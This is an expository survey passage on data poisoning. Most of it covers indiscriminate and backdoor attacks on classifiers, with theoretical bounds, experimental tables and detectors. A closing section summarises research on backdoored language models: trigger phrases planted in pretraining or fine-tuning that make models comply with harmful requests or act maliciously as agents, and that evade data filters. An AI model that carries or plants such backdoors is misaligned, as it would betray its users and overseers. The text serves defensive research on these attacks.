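The gap between digits and emails appears with other attacks too. Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the leading attacks against undefended SVMs and logistic regression with a 3% budget in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one data set, but the rise in error ranged from about 2 to 33 percentage points across data sets.

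They explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the weight vector $w$ of the classifier trained on clean data. The *projected separability* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes:

$$\mathrm{Sep}_w=\big|\,\mathbb E[w^\top x\mid y=+1]-\mathbb E[w^\top x\mid y=-1]\,\big|.$$

The *projected standard deviation*, $\mathrm{SD}_w$, is the spread of the scores within the classes. The *projected constraint size* is the difference between the highest and the lowest score that a permitted poisoning point can have:

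$$\mathrm{Size}_w=\max_{x\in\mathcal C} w^\top x-\min_{x\in\mathcal C} w^\top x.$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of permitted points, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Well-separated, compact classes give the clean classifier a low loss, and a small constraint size limits how hard one poisoning point can pull. For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues proved that no attack can raise the error above

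$$L_{\text{clean}}+\epsilon\,(1+\mathrm{Size}_w),$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean classifier's average loss. This is the ceiling $U(\theta)$ with the clean classifier as $\theta$ and the constraint size standing in for the worst loss. (For the logistic loss, an error can cost as little as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the corresponding ceiling on the error rate has to be divided by that number.)

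The formula gives only a loose upper limit on error. The ratio of separability to constraint size that Suya and colleagues measured on MNIST 1–7 implies a limit of at least 29%, while the best attack reached an error of 3.6%. For Enron, the limit is above 60%, compared with 34.8% for the best attack. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the clean classifier may not be the best model to use in the formula. The formula is more useful for identifying which properties of the data matter.

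They also worked out the optimal attack exactly for a simple case with one feature, two Gaussian classes of equal size and spread, and a classifier whose weight is 1 or −1 and whose offset can take any value. If poisoned points must lie between $-u$ and $u$, the attacker needs only two positions, $-u$ with a positive label and $u$ with a negative one. The attack either shifts the boundary a little or reverses the classifier.

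With class centres at −1.5 and 1.5 and a variance of 0.6, the spacing and spread that Biggio and colleagues used in their first test, the clean error is 2.64%. By the formula, the best shift with a 3% budget raises it to only 2.69%. Reversing the classifier would raise it to 97.4%, but that requires a permitted range of about $u = 78$. An ordinary SVM can also shrink its weight, which the theorem does not allow. Near a weight of zero, the clean data pull the weight up with an average force of 1.5 and the poisoning points pull it down with a force of $0.03u$, so without regularisation the reversal happens beyond $u = 50$. In the 2012 test, the permitted range ended at 4, which helps explain why the damage was so small.

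A related calculation gives the number of points an attacker needs to install a particular classifier. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a lower bound on that number in their 2020 paper on model-targeted attacks, and a simple version takes one step. If training ends at the attacker's target $\theta^*$, no other model $\theta$ has a lower total loss. The poisoning points must therefore make up for everything that $\theta$ would save on the clean data. Ignoring regularisation, the number of poisoning points $m$ satisfies

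$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\sum_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(\theta^*;x,y)-\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]}{\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal C}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta^*;x,y)\big]}.$$

In the Gaussian example with $u = 4$, suppose the attacker's target is the reversed classifier, with a weight of −1. The original classifier's loss is lower than the target's by about 2.38 per clean example, and each poisoning point can offset at most 5 of the total difference. The attacker therefore needs at least 48 poisoning points for every 100 clean examples.

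The measurements on real data mostly fit the theory. For linear SVMs with a 3% budget, Suya and colleagues report:

| Data set | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Sep / SD | Sep / Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
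| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error on clean data does not mean a dataset is hard to poison. Removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary made the Enron dataset almost perfectly separable but left it just as easy to poison. The Adult dataset has a high error even without poisoning, and poisoning barely raises it.

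The evidence covers only seven data sets from four sources. Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues left out test examples that the clean classifier already gets wrong. They say they show a correlation and have not established a cause, although in a preliminary test on MNIST 1–7 the vulnerability changed gradually as they varied one factor and held the other fixed.

A test with the sphere and slab filters on Enron also suggests that neither ratio is enough by itself. The filters raised the ratio of separability to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for MNIST 4–9, but the classes overlapped as much as before. Poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters.

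### An exact formulation for logistic regression

An upper bound on the damage from every attack may be far above what any attacker can achieve. Finding the true maximum requires solving the attacker's bilevel problem, which Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt attempted for logistic regression in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Their attacker adds $q$ points with preset labels and chooses each feature between 0 and 1 to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. The victim trains with a squared penalty and does not filter the data.

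Their first step turns the two nested problems into one. As Mei and Zhu did, they replace the training run with the condition that the gradient is zero at the trained weights $\beta$, which here include the offset:

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,x_i+2\lambda\beta=0.$$

The sum covers the clean and the poisoned examples, $y_i$ is 0 or 1, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. Mei and Zhu differentiated such an equation to get a gradient, whereas Costa and colleagues keep it as a constraint and let a solver vary the weights and the poisoning features together. The resulting problem is equivalent to the original but not convex, because every training example adds an S-shaped function that turns its score into a probability, and because the poisoning features are multiplied by other unknowns.

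The convex reformulation deals with the S-shaped functions. For each example, let $t$ be its score, with the sign chosen so that a positive $t$ means a wrong prediction. Its loss is $\varphi(t)=\log(1+e^t)$. Let $\alpha$ be a new variable between 0 and 1 that is meant to equal the probability the model gives to the wrong label. For any $t$ and $\alpha$,

$$\varphi(t)+\varphi^*(\alpha)-\alpha t\ \ge\ 0,\qquad \varphi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

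and the left-hand side is zero only if $\alpha$ has the correct value, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. If these gaps add up to zero over all examples, every $\alpha$ must be correct.

The sum of the gaps still contains the products $\alpha_i t_i$, which are not convex. But multiplying the training equation by $\beta$ shows that they add up to $-2\lambda\|\beta\|^2$. After this substitution, the requirement becomes

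$$\sum_i\big[\varphi(t_i)+\varphi^*(\alpha_i)\big]+2\lambda\|\beta\|^2\ \le\ 0,$$

which is convex. A single inequality has replaced an S-shaped equation for every example.

The earlier example with two training points, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1, illustrates the inequality. In this example $2\lambda = 1$, and the training equation makes each $\alpha$ equal to half the weight. At the trained weight of 0.675, the sum over the two examples is −0.455 and the penalty term is 0.455, so the inequality holds with equality. At a weight of 0.5, the two terms are −0.177 and 0.25, and their sum is positive. The inequality therefore fails, as it should, because training would not produce this weight.

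The same substitution makes the attacker's objective concave, and therefore easier to maximise. Finally, Costa and colleagues replace the features $x_k$ of each poisoning point with the product $h_k=\alpha_k x_k$, which makes the training equation linear. The only remaining non-convex part is one equation per poisoning point, $\alpha_k t_k=\pm\beta^\top h_k$, where the sign depends on the label. The number of non-convex terms therefore depends on the number of poisoning points and features, not on the number of clean examples.

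### The best attack found and the bound on all attacks

A global solver bounds the maximum loss in such a problem from below and above. The loss from any attack it finds is a lower bound. For the upper bound, it divides the ranges of the variables into smaller boxes and, within each box, replaces every product of two variables with linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. The relaxed problem is convex, and its optimal value is an upper bound on the loss from any attack in that box. The solver discards boxes whose upper bound is below the loss from the best attack found so far and subdivides the others. If the overall upper bound equals the best attack's loss, that attack is certified as the global optimum. Otherwise an optimality gap remains, defined as the difference between the two as a percentage of the best attack's loss.

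This procedure needs finite ranges for the variables. All-zero weights assign every example a probability of one half and a loss of $\log 2$, for a total of $N\log 2$ over $N$ examples. The loss is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the trained weights, where the training equation sets its gradient to $-2\lambda\beta$. Costa and colleagues evaluate this tangent at zero to show that the trained model's loss plus $2\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ is at most $N\log 2$. The length of $\beta$ therefore stays below $\sqrt{N\log 2/(2\lambda)}$, which is about 22 for their training set of 1,380 Spambase emails and 69 poisoning points. The same inequality also caps the loss on the clean data at $N\log 2$, without any optimisation.

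They first ran a fast local solver from five random starting points to measure the damage an ordinary attack does. They used eight data sets, trained on 30% of each and set $\lambda = 1$. Then they gave a global solver, SCIP, one hour for each problem. The accuracy figures below are averages over five random splits, and the losses come from one split with a 5% budget.

| Data set | Accuracy lost at 5% (points) | Accuracy lost at 20% (points) | Loss of best attack | Bound on all attacks | Gap (%) |
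|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0 |
| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2 |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9.0 |
| College | 14.4 | 18.5 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23.1 |
| OJ (juice brands) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 150.4 | 180.4 | 19.9 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18.3 |
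| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0 |

Local attacks can be severe. On Spambase, 5% poisoned emails lowered accuracy by 26 points, and on Banknote a 20% poisoning budget lowered it by 29. The loss on Smarket was tiny, but the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall and the result is not evidence of robustness. The attack generally took less than a second, but up to about a minute on Spambase.

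More poison did not always cause more errors. On Spambase, accuracy hardly changed as the poisoning budget rose from 5% to 20%, but the loss the attacker was maximising kept rising, from about 908 to 998. This can happen because the attacker can push predicted probabilities further in the wrong direction without changing the predicted classes.

None of the global solver's 128 runs, which covered eight data sets, four budgets and four versions of the problem, certified an optimum within the hour. The convex reformulation still improved on the upper bound that takes no optimisation in all 32 combinations of data set and budget, leaving gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%. The direct formulation never improved on that bound, so its gaps reached 227%. On Biopsy at a 5% budget, for example, the largest loss an attacker can cause is at least 45.6, and the upper bound is 73.8 with the reformulation and 149.0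 with the direct formulation.

The reformulation was worse at producing attacks. With the same simple bounds on the variables, it found an attack in 26 of the 32 cases, while the direct formulation found one in 29. With additional, tighter bounds, the reformulation found one in 24 cases and the direct formulation in all 32. The reformulation's advantage in the upper limits also tended to shrink as the budget grew.

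A small gap can reflect the dataset rather than the solver's performance. The best attack on Smarket has an average loss of 0.70 per clean training example, and the best on Spambase has 0.66. Both are close to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss of a model that gives every example a probability of one half. The simple ceiling is only slightly higher, so the gap is small before the solver runs. On Biopsy, the clean classes are easier to separate and the attack's loss is much lower, so the solver must rule out a much wider range of losses.

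These bounds also don't guarantee accuracy. Each error adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss, so dividing a bound by $\log 2$ gives the largest number of errors it allows. The best result is for Biopsy at 5%, where the limit is 106 errors on 205 clean training examples. On Spambase, the bound allows every email to be misclassified. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates for the two image tasks were much stronger, but they applied to victims who filter their data, and above a budget of about 5% the filter needed an oracle's knowledge.

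Costa and colleagues treat all features as continuous, so some of their poisoning points may not correspond to anything that could exist, and the best attacks in the table may be impossible to build. For a defender this errs on the safe side, since a real attacker has fewer options.

In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) allowed for categorical features, such as product type. Gradient methods cannot move gradually from one category to another, so the researchers modelled each category as a yes-or-no decision and combined these decisions with the continuous features in a single problem. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation*, they derived limits on the victim's weights to help the solver, but could still prove optimality only for toy examples. For larger cases they used a heuristic that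 quickly finds good attacks.

### A heuristic that skips the inner problem

If certifying the best attack is infeasible even for a few hundred training examples, an attacker may not bother to approximate it, as Cinà and colleagues argued in 2021. Their simple attack places mislabelled points where the other class is densest. It lowered the accuracy of linear digit classifiers about as much as the gradient attack did, in seconds instead of minutes.

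Later papers call it beta poisoning, after the coefficients $\beta_i$ with which it mixes a few sample images $x_i$ of the class under attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\beta}\ P\Big(\sum_i\beta_i x_i\ \Big|\ y_t\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the class under attack and $P$ is an estimate of how densely its examples fill the space around a point. The mixture then enters the training set with the label of another class. The victim's model appears nowhere in this formula, so there is no inner training problem to solve.

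The gradient attack is only a local method, so matching it does not show that beta poisoning is close to the worst case. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful points lay on the edge of the feasible set. Beta poisoning puts its points in the middle of a class, so it probably does much less damage than the attacker could when the permitted range is wide. Its speed advantage also matters less on small tabular datasets, where Costa and colleagues' local attack ran in under a second.

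The heuristic's regularity makes it easy to recognise. Gulciftci and Gursoy noticed that its points lie close together and near the mean of the class under attack, and built four detectors on this observation:

- One flags a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- One flags a point if the most common label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.
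- One looks for a tight cluster near the mean of the opposite class.
- One uses a distance threshold instead of clustering to find points near that mean.

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the detectors based on neighbour distance and on the distance threshold found every poisoning point and flagged no clean ones. The clustering detector was perfect on MNIST and nearly perfect on CIFAR-10. The label comparison did somewhat worse, mostly because it flagged clean points.

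The neighbour-distance detector flags points that are unusually close together. Koh and colleagues' attackers could get past filters that look for isolated points by clustering their own, but that clustering exposes them to this detector. Even a single point at the centre of a class tends to stand out, because the average squared distance between two members of a class is twice that between a member and the class mean.

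But the detectors are tailored to one attack. An attacker who knows about them could choose less central positions or spread the points out, though this would reduce the damage. Koh and colleagues warned in 2018 that defences tested only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. That concern still applies here, because the detectors achieved their perfect scores against a fixed heuristic.

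## Why the method did not carry over to deep networks, and what backdoor attacks did instead

Muñoz-González and colleagues could not tell whether their convolutional network had resisted poisoning or their attack had been too weak. Five years later, Lu, Kamath and Yu ran a more demanding test in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). They used full data sets with all ten classes, gave the attacker a budget of 3%, and ran the same attack on models from logistic regression to ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier.

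### A game between attacker and victim

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker leads by choosing the poisoning points and the victim responds by training on them. This is the same bilevel problem, and the attacker again follows the implicit gradient, computed from Hessian-vector products. But the attacker doesn't wait for training to converge, so the implicit gradient is only an approximation. The victim's network takes 20 training steps after each step by the attacker, who then computes a new gradient at the network's current parameters.

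Lu and colleagues' larger departure from earlier attacks was to train a second network to generate the poisoning points. Most earlier attacks optimised one point at a time, which is slow when 3% of the training set means more than a thousand images. The second network takes a training image and its label and produces a changed image, and the attacker adjusts this network's weights instead of individual pixels. One pass can produce tens of thousands of poisoning points, and the running time does not depend on the budget. The images keep their correct labels, but the attack does not limit how much the images can change.

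The team then retrained each victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The last three columns show how many percentage points of test accuracy it lost:

| Data and victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flips | Back-gradient | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
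| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

On logistic regression, the back-gradient attack was nearly as effective as the new one. On the MNIST convolutional network, it ran for 2,153 hours, about 90 days, and lowered the victim's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The new attack took 75 hours. The CIFAR-10 experiments left out the back-gradient attack because it required too much computation.

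Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression, and convolutional networks more robust still. The MNIST results support this ranking in percentage points, but the order reverses when the increases are measured relative to each model's error before the attack. The convolutional network's error more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while that of logistic regression rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%. ResNet-18's error also roughly doubled. Even the largest of these increases is small compared with the 32 percentage points that the same budget added to a linear SVM's error on the Enron emails.

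The transfer results also differ from those of 2017, when poisoning points computed against linear models transferred best. Here the convolutional network was the best surrogate. Poisoning points computed against it lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as a direct attack, and logistic regression's by 3.22, more than a direct attack. Poisoning points computed against logistic regression hardly affected either network.

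### How much poison a bad model needs

The 2022 attack changed the networks' weights a lot but did little harm. It moved the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their original length and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights directly could lower accuracy by almost 25 points with a change of 50%. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether poisoning can produce such harmful weights, and how much poisoned data that would take.

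Training can end at a given set of weights only if the gradients of the clean and the poisoning points cancel there. Take logistic regression with two classes and no penalty. Let $t_i = y_i\,w^{*\top}x_i$, where $w^*$ is the target, so that $t_i$ is positive if the target classifies example $i$ correctly. Cancellation then requires

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}+\sum_{\text{poison}}\frac{t_j}{1+e^{t_j}}=0.$$

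A target that misclassifies most of the clean data makes the first sum negative. A poisoning point can add at most 0.2785 to the second, the constant that also determined the size of Liu and Zhu's smallest training sets. The number of poisoning points $m$ must therefore satisfy

$$m\ \ge\ -\frac{1}{0.2785}\sum_{\text{clean}}\frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}.$$

Lu and colleagues proved that this many points are also enough if the attacker can place them anywhere. Under the squared loss, a point's contribution has no such cap, and an attacker with any budget above zero can produce any linear model.

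With a positive point at 1, a negative one at −1 and no offset, a weight of −1 misclassifies both points. Each contributes −0.731 to the gradient of the loss, so the attacker needs at least six poisoning points (the exact bound is 5.25). A weight of −0.1 also misclassifies both, but with much less confidence, and the attacker can produce it with a single negative point at about 2.4.

For any given target, the bound grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. If the clean set doubles and keeps the same distribution, the attacker needs twice as many points.

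For a neural network, the same argument applies to the last layer and gives only a necessary condition. Lu and colleagues report thresholds of 0.98 to 2.48 times the size of the clean training set for their main targets, but these come from the two-class formula, which they used for ten or more classes because it predicted the results better. The limit they proved is about a quarter as high for ten classes and about an eleventh as high for the larger TinyImageNet data set.

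They also turned the condition into an attack, which they call gradient cancelling. The attacker corrupts the weights of a clean network to obtain a harmful target, then looks for points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that target. Because the target stays fixed, the attacker never has to retrain the network along the way. With a 3% budget, the victims lost the following numbers of percentage points:

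| Attack | Logistic regression (MNIST) | Convolutional network (MNIST) | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 attack | 2.79 | 1.11 | 5.54 |
| Gradient cancelling | 22.97 | 9.55 | 13.73 |
| The same, with pixel values clipped | 11.28 | 5.87 | not reported |
| The same, with the target weights halved | 44.11 | 12.03 | not reported |

Halving the weights of a linear classifier does not change its predictions, but it makes the classifier less confident in its mistakes and so easier for an attacker to reach, as in the two-point example. The clipped figures are more realistic because, without clipping, pixel values can leave the range found in the clean images, and an attacker could not save such images as ordinary image files.

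The attacker could do harm without reaching the threshold. For ResNet-18, the target weights would have lowered accuracy by 21.69 points. A poisoning budget of 3% lowered it by 13.73 points, although the estimated threshold was 129%. This is possible because many weights other than the target weights also make a network perform badly.

Sever, a defence that removes training points with outlying gradients, reduced the loss of the MNIST convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.55 points. Like most work in this line, the attack also assumes that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the victim's architecture.

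### What made deep networks hard to poison

Deep networks seemed resistant in large part because the attacks were weak. Even with clipping, gradient cancelling did more than 60 times as much damage to the MNIST convolutional network as the back-gradient attack did with the same budget. Researchers have also suggested that several properties of deep networks and their training data might protect them, but the evidence for these is uneven.

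**Non-convex training.** A network's loss has many minima, so training may not reach the one the attacker planned for. Attacks built on convexity fail against such networks. Lu and colleagues' adaptation of Steinhardt and colleagues' attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points but slightly raised that of both MNIST networks. This is a weakness of the attack, though, and the 2023 experiments suggest that non-convexity itself offers a network little protection. With budgets at the estimated threshold, retraining from scratch still led to solutions nearly as bad as the attacker's target. The MNIST convolutional network lost 23.77 points of accuracy, compared with 24.78 at the target weights, and ResNet-18 lost 19.98, compared with 21.69.

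**Random starting weights and data order.** This explanation is still a conjecture for indiscriminate attacks. The 2023 experiments used the same random seed for every retraining run, so they cannot test it. The 2022 results varied little over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.1 points, but the team does not say what differed between the runs. The transfer results count against the explanation, because points that harm a network with a different architecture would probably also harm the same network with different starting weights. Randomness matters more to an attacker who needs to change one particular prediction, since single predictions vary from run to run far more than average accuracy does.

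A linear classifier has to trade off fitting a mislabelled point against fitting the others, whereas a large network might have enough spare capacity to fit it with a small local adjustment that leaves other predictions unchanged. The label-flip results are consistent with this explanation. Flipping 3% of labels lowered accuracy by 1.52 points for logistic regression and by at most 0.05 points for the two MNIST networks. Koh and colleagues had also found that more constrained linear models can be easier to poison.

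However, Lu and colleagues did not check whether the networks had fitted the flipped images, and they did not vary capacity by itself. ResNet-18 is much larger than the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, and it lost more accuracy. Capacity may explain why networks lose little accuracy to unoptimised poisoning, but it did not protect them from optimised points.

Lu and colleagues also report that label flips with a budget of 100% lowered the MNIST networks' accuracy by only about 0.1 points. This seems inconsistent with their definition of the attack, which makes each flipped point a copy of a training image. Most images would then appear once with the right label and once with a wrong one, so the training data should give a network no basis for preferring either label.

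**Large training sets.** The team ran the 2012 SVM attack and the back-gradient attack on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, always with a 3% budget. Both attacks became weaker as the sets grew. The poisoned share stayed the same, so dilution alone can't explain the result. More clean data also constrain the model more tightly. This helps to explain why experiments with 100 or 1,000 examples looked alarming, but it doesn't separate deep models from shallow ones, because it holds for SVMs too.

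### Teaching the network a trigger

In 2017, two groups trained networks to make errors only when an input contained a trigger, rather than lowering accuracy in general.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and then checks it on private validation images. An indiscriminate attack would fail this check, so the attacker wants a network that does well on ordinary images and misbehaves only on those with the trigger. The attacker controls the whole training process, far more than Biggio's or Lu's attacker does, but Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned data. They added images with the trigger and a false label to the training set, then trained the network in the usual way.

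On MNIST the trigger could be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. In one version, the network was trained to read every triggered digit as the next digit up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an unpoisoned network. Some of the filters in its first layer responded only to the trigger. The attack still worked when 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Gu and colleagues describe this share as "only" 10%, but it is large by the standards of SVM attacks.

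They then put small stickers on American traffic signs. With each of three stickers, the backdoored network misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for a network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. But when the network's trigger was a picture of a bomb, its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, down from 88.3% without a backdoor, which an attentive customer might have noticed.

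The backdoor partly survived when a user retrained the last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The average drop of 25% given in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the attacker also edited the network's weights to amplify the neurons that detect the trigger.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can create a backdoor just by adding a small number of training examples. The backdoors had success rates above 90%, and some used triggers that an attacker could use in the physical world, which matters for systems that verify identity. None of the defences the researchers tried could detect or remove the poisoning.

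Neither group needed an implicit gradient, because the trigger never occurs in the clean data, so those data don't conflict with the poisoning points. An indiscriminate attacker, by contrast, has to work out how a model will compromise between poisoning points and clean data that conflict with them.

A linear classifier is enough to show the difference. Suppose that one feature is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that it is 0 in all the clean data. The clean examples then exert no pull on its weight $v$. The attacker adds $m$ points that carry the trigger and a negative label, and that would otherwise have a score of 2. If there is enough clean data to hold the other weights in place, logistic regression with the penalty $\tfrac12 v^2$ settles where

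$$\frac{m}{1+e^{-(2+v)}}=-v.$$

With one poisoning point, $v$ is about −0.77 and triggered inputs keep a positive score. With four points, $v=-2$ and the score is exactly zero. With ten, $v$ is about −2.9 and the score is negative. The equation does not include the number of clean examples, so ten points are enough whether the victim has a thousand clean examples or a billion, as long as the penalty stays the same.

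### Optimisation for a single target

A backdoor is useless to an attacker who can't put the trigger on the input. To get a particular, unaltered photograph misclassified, the attacker has to design the poison for that photograph, and researchers returned to optimisation to do this. They made the computation practical by replacing the victim's full training run with something simpler.

*Poison Frogs* (Shafahi et al., 2018) leaves training out of the calculation by assuming that the feature layers stay fixed, so the attack needed many more images when all layers could change.

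*MetaPoison* (2020) keeps the bilevel problem but follows training for only a few steps at a time, which avoids most of the computation in the back-gradient method. It averages the resulting gradients over several networks, so the poisoning points depend less on the state of any one network. Lu and colleagues used two steps and 24 networks when they ran it.

Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching in 2021. It uses a network that has already finished training and holds it fixed. Let $x_t$ be the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants it to get. The attacker makes small changes to the poisoning points so as to minimise

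$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(y_{\text{adv}},s_\theta(x_t)\big),\ \nabla_\theta\!\!\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\!\!\ell\big(y,s_\theta(x)\big)\Big).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that fits the poisoning points also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the target. The attack uses the direction of one gradient to approximate a whole training run. Lu and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that matching directions does not guarantee that retraining will produce the model the attacker wants.

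These shortcuts were less effective for indiscriminate attacks. With a 3% budget on CIFAR-10, an adapted *MetaPoison* reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points and gradient matching reduced it by 6.01, less than half the drop from gradient cancelling. This is probably because an indiscriminate attacker has to change thousands of predictions, most of them supported by many similar clean examples, while a targeted attacker has to change only one, which the clean data may support only weakly.

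### Deep networks and language models in 2025 and 2026

Indiscriminate attacks on deep image classifiers have become much stronger since 2017. The 2025 attack that differentiates through training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 14 points with 2.5% of the data poisoned. Gradient cancelling had caused a similar drop in ResNet-18 with 3%. This damage is serious, but an owner who checks accuracy on trusted images would notice it, and causing it still takes hundreds or thousands of poisoned images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses plain label flipping to study indiscriminate damage, and contrasts it with backdoors.

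Concern has largely moved to language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

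Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Inserting 250 of them created a working backdoor at every model size, but inserting 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and more than 20 times that share of the smallest model's, yet the backdoor was about equally effective in both.

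The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the model behaved normally without it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

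This is the opposite of what the 2023 theory implies for indiscriminate attacks, where the number of points needed to reach a given bad model grows with the amount of clean data. By analogy with the toy classifier with a trigger feature, more clean text without the trigger may do little to contradict the poisoned documents, but this explanation is not established. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour, and they mention that larger models learn from fewer examples.

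In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a theory of the trade-off between the poisoned share $\pi$ and the trigger strength $\alpha$. They study two Gaussian classes in which clean inputs also vary along the trigger direction, so the clean data offer some resistance to the attack. The trigger strength needed for an attack grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear model or a network with frozen features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a single neuron with a quadratic feature aligned with the trigger. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model and about three times as strong for the neuron. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$.

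In their experiments with image classifiers, networks that learn their own features could also be backdoored with weaker triggers. Feature learning, the main strength of deep networks, therefore also makes them more vulnerable to backdoors. The theory is consistent with the results on language models but doesn't fully explain them, because for a trigger of fixed strength it still requires the attacker to poison a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents.

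Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive the realistic safety training that follows. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, which left open whether their results extend to more complex ones.

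*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines both, using backdoors designed for models that carry out tasks on a computer, and follows the poisoned models through several later stages of training. An owner would have had trouble noticing the backdoors, because after those stages the models produced the malicious output in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger and were as capable as models trained on clean data.

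Filtering the data may not be enough either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack on language models that still worked against all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example. They recommend that developers also inspect their models' internals and audit the models after training.
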